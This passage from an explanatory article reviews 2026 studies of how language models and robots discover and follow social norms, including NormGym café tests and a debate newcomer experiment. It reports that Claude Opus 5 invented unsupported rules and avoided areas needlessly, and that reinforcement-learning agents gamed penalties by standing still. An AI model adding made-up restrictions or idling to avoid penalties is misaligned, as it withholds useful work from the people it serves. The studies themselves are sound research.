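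Looking up general norms helped little. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro five norms retrieved from a database of 150,000 entries, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they instead described the relevant facts of the scene, such as which objects were present and where, without mentioning a norm, compliance rose to 67.1%, almost as high as the 70.4% it reached with the exact rule. For Ana's robot, "the chisel is on Ana's bench" might be more useful than "people dislike others taking their tools". But a person had chosen the facts in the researchers' descriptions because they mattered for the norm, and that choice was itself a hint. A robot would have to pick out the relevant facts from everything it could see.

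Zhao and colleagues also provide a reason not to read too much into the reversed Seollal rules. Even with the exact rule in the prompt, their models both complied and reached the goal in only about half of the trials. As the guidance became clearer, the models failed to identify the norm less often, but the share of trials in which they gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These models were older than the best ones in the household test, and they planned a whole series of actions from one view of the scene. Still, putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that a robot will follow it.

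A model that recognises a norm in a story will not necessarily act on it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) asked five models about well-known norms, such as not littering, in short stories. The models generally did worse when they saw the stories as comic strips than when they read them as text. GPT-4o answered more than 96% of the questions about the written stories correctly. The same model passed only 37% of the Seollal episodes, in which it had to notice what was happening and control a robot.

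Norms can also determine which object a request refers to. Someone who says "hand me the mug" probably wants a clean one if they are serving coffee and a dirty one if they are washing up. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 9,000 written scenes of this kind. Listing the relevant norms in the prompt raised average accuracy from 44.1% to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1's from 59.6% to 99.6%.

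The models may have improved partly because the list showed them which of several reasonable interpretations the researchers counted as correct. The researchers built the scenes from 51 examples they had shown to people, who could select more than one object. Depending on the norm, people selected the intended object alone in only 31% to 65% of their responses. The models' low scores without the list therefore don't show that they understood the requests much worse than people did.

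### Norms that nobody states

The customs a language model learned in training don't help a robot with a norm that exists only in one workshop. If nobody states that norm, the robot has to discover it. Researchers use the term "normative competence" for the ability to infer which norms a group enforces from how its members behave and react, and to adjust to those norms.

*NormGym*, a test from November 2026, measures this ability with 50 arbitrary norms that a model could not know from training. A newcomer enters a simulated café with six to ten other agents and has its own tasks, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears beside it for one step. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are always violations to see.

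The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, it chooses a move and writes down its best guess. The researchers then hold its final guess fixed and test the newcomer in the café and in a new place, such as a bank or library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route would break the norm. To succeed, the newcomer must reach both of its goals without a violation. The penalty for a violation is twice the reward for reaching a goal, so breaking the norm never brings a net gain.

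Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of the café tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while none of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3%. The tasks themselves were easy for Opus 5, which achieved 95.7% of its goals when violations did not count. It also applied what it had learned fairly well in new places, with 51.3% success.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the norm as a stated rule, which allows a direct comparison with the case where the model had to discover it.

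| Kind of norm | Example | Success when the model had to discover it | Success when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 100% |
| Individual procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | Sit in the area for your shirt colour | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All 50 norms | | 44.0% | 90.7% |

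In the 150 café tests, the model succeeded about 66 times when it had to discover the norm and 136 times when it was told, a difference of 46.7 percentage points. Telling it the norm prevented about 70 of its 84 failures. It could usually follow the norms once told, even those for zigzag queues, which it seldom worked out for itself.

The researchers reported this comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap for Opus 5 could be at most 44.7 points, even if telling it the norm produced perfect behaviour. The published results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may be better at discovering norms.

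The human score of 88.0% reflects the best performance on each norm, not the average, because the researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If each person had an even chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would do so about 94% of the time. The result therefore shows that people can learn most of the norms, but not that an ordinary person would beat Opus 5.

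Learning a norm in the café is in some ways easier than in a real workshop. The prompt stated that the models' task was to infer a norm, and every violation drew an immediate and correct sanction. Ana's robot would first have to infer that there was a norm, and a violation might go unsanctioned if Ana was out of the room. But her norms would make more sense than a zigzag queue. A robot could use information about why people protect sharp tools to make a useful first guess about the norm for her chisels.

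### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models improved their guesses most after breaking the norm themselves. They learned less when another agent broke it, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. This is a bad way for a robot to learn a workshop's norms, because the robot would have to upset people to find out what they minded. Most of the human participants said they had relied mainly on watching the others, or equally on watching and on their own violations.

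In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this rule for 56 steps, during which other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. Since every real violation drew a red cross, a single unpunished move should have ruled it out. The model revised the rule only after one of its own moves drew a penalty. The Bayesian newcomer in the simulated orchard would have counted each of those unpunished moves as evidence against the rule.

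The way the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of the difference. According to the published prompts, the model received a written notice when it had just earned a penalty, and the software kept a list of the model's earlier penalties in memory. Another agent's penalty appeared only as a cross in one picture. The models might have learned more from others if they had been given a written record of everyone's penalties. This explanation is less convincing for the 173 moves, because the model received every agent's position in words at each step.

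The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps. After that, their guesses improved little, even though they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. They also tended to add rules that did not exist. In one run, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but also invented a compulsory exit route and areas to keep out of. A robot with such beliefs might never offend Ana, but it would avoid parts of the workshop unnecessarily. Overall, 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final guesses were unsupported additions, and another 29% only restated its instructions.

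### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer also has to distinguish norms from habits that people merely happen to share. *NormGym* tested this with eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, giving all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms but did worse with the other two, which banned the use of a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way.

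Wynn and colleagues found much more copying in a different setting, where the newcomer was a small language model joining a written debate about difficult exam questions. The other participants shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response."

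A memory of the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even with a leading model, Claude Sonnet. Performance improved considerably when the researchers added a separate step for examining the debates and editing the newcomer's message accordingly. A robot may therefore also need an explicit step for inferring norms from the evidence it stores. This step would be simple to add to a household robot's memory, which might otherwise record that Ana frowned on Tuesday without drawing a conclusion from it.

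But the extra step did not make the newcomer selective about what it copied. When individual participants had quirks that nobody enforced, the models copied these along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave participants long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying. Accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the newcomer role.

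Two differences between the tests may explain the contrast. A red cross shows which agent broke a norm and when, while "No response" leaves the newcomer to guess what was wrong with a whole message. *NormGym* also tested the extra habits only with norms that the model had already learned perfectly. Ana's reactions would probably be less informative than a red cross but more informative than silence. If she spoke up when the robot took a chisel, the robot would be more likely to ignore the fact that she always hums while planing.

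### What more training can change

Changing the weights could in principle make a robot better at discovering norms. *NormGym* includes two tests of this. The first trained networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, using a separate network for each norm and a million steps of practice, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The better of two designs succeeded in 12.7% of the café tests and 2.0% of tests in new places.

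Many of these networks had learned to avoid penalties by standing still. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they only waited. With extra rewards for moving towards the goal, the better design started moving again and achieved 54.7% of its goals, up from 16.0%. But the rate at which it reached both goals without a violation fell to 7.3%.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never succeeded. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether others' actions violated norms raised its success rate to 13.7%, the best result of four training methods.

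Training the model only to judge acts raised its accuracy at spotting violations from 53.4% to 79.9%, but it never succeeded in the full test. None of the methods made the model revise its guesses much after watching others. The model could learn to judge a single act from a history the researchers supplied, but it did not learn to gather and use such evidence over 200 steps. A larger model might benefit more.

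Training was better at teaching a robot to use its tools. Kim and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on about 500,000 examples of robots acting and talking with people. Its success rate rose from 26.8% to 52.9% over the six household weeks, and from 35% to 54% in the Seollal week. It searched its memory in 82% of episodes, up from 14%. Most of the gain came from carrying out its decisions properly, such as actually speaking its replies. The training data also included episodes from the same simulator, so the researchers do not treat the gain as evidence of better social reasoning elsewhere.

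These results suggest that the weights are a reasonable place for habits that are useful in every home, such as checking the memory before touching someone's belongings. Ana's own rules seem better kept in the prompt or the memory, where she can change them the same day.

### A rule and contrary experience

Neither of the two main tests gave a model a rule and then experience that contradicted it. In the household test, the house rules were always right, and the robot's history contained only correct behaviour. In *NormGym*, the café agents enforced the same norm that the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests were also simulations, in which programs stood in for the people whose reactions a robot would have to interpret.

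The closest evidence is indirect. Models followed a stated rule over a custom in 56 of 57 cases, and some kept applying a restriction after Grandma had lifted it. They also learned little from watching others. These results suggest that a robot with Ana's rule in its prompt might keep obeying it long after everyone, including Ana, had stopped caring about it, much as the adults in the mouse game trusted a false hint despite many empty holes. This is still a guess, because a model that makes little use of others' behavior when it has to discover a norm might use it more when that behavior clearly contradicts a rule it already has.

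A small change to *NormGym* would test this. Researchers could tell the newcomer about a norm that the café had abandoned, then count how many unpunished violations it watched before it stopped obeying. One should be enough, because every violation of a current norm in the café earns a red cross. They could then hide some of the crosses, as if the person who minded had left the room, and see whether the newcomer waited for more evidence before it stopped obeying.
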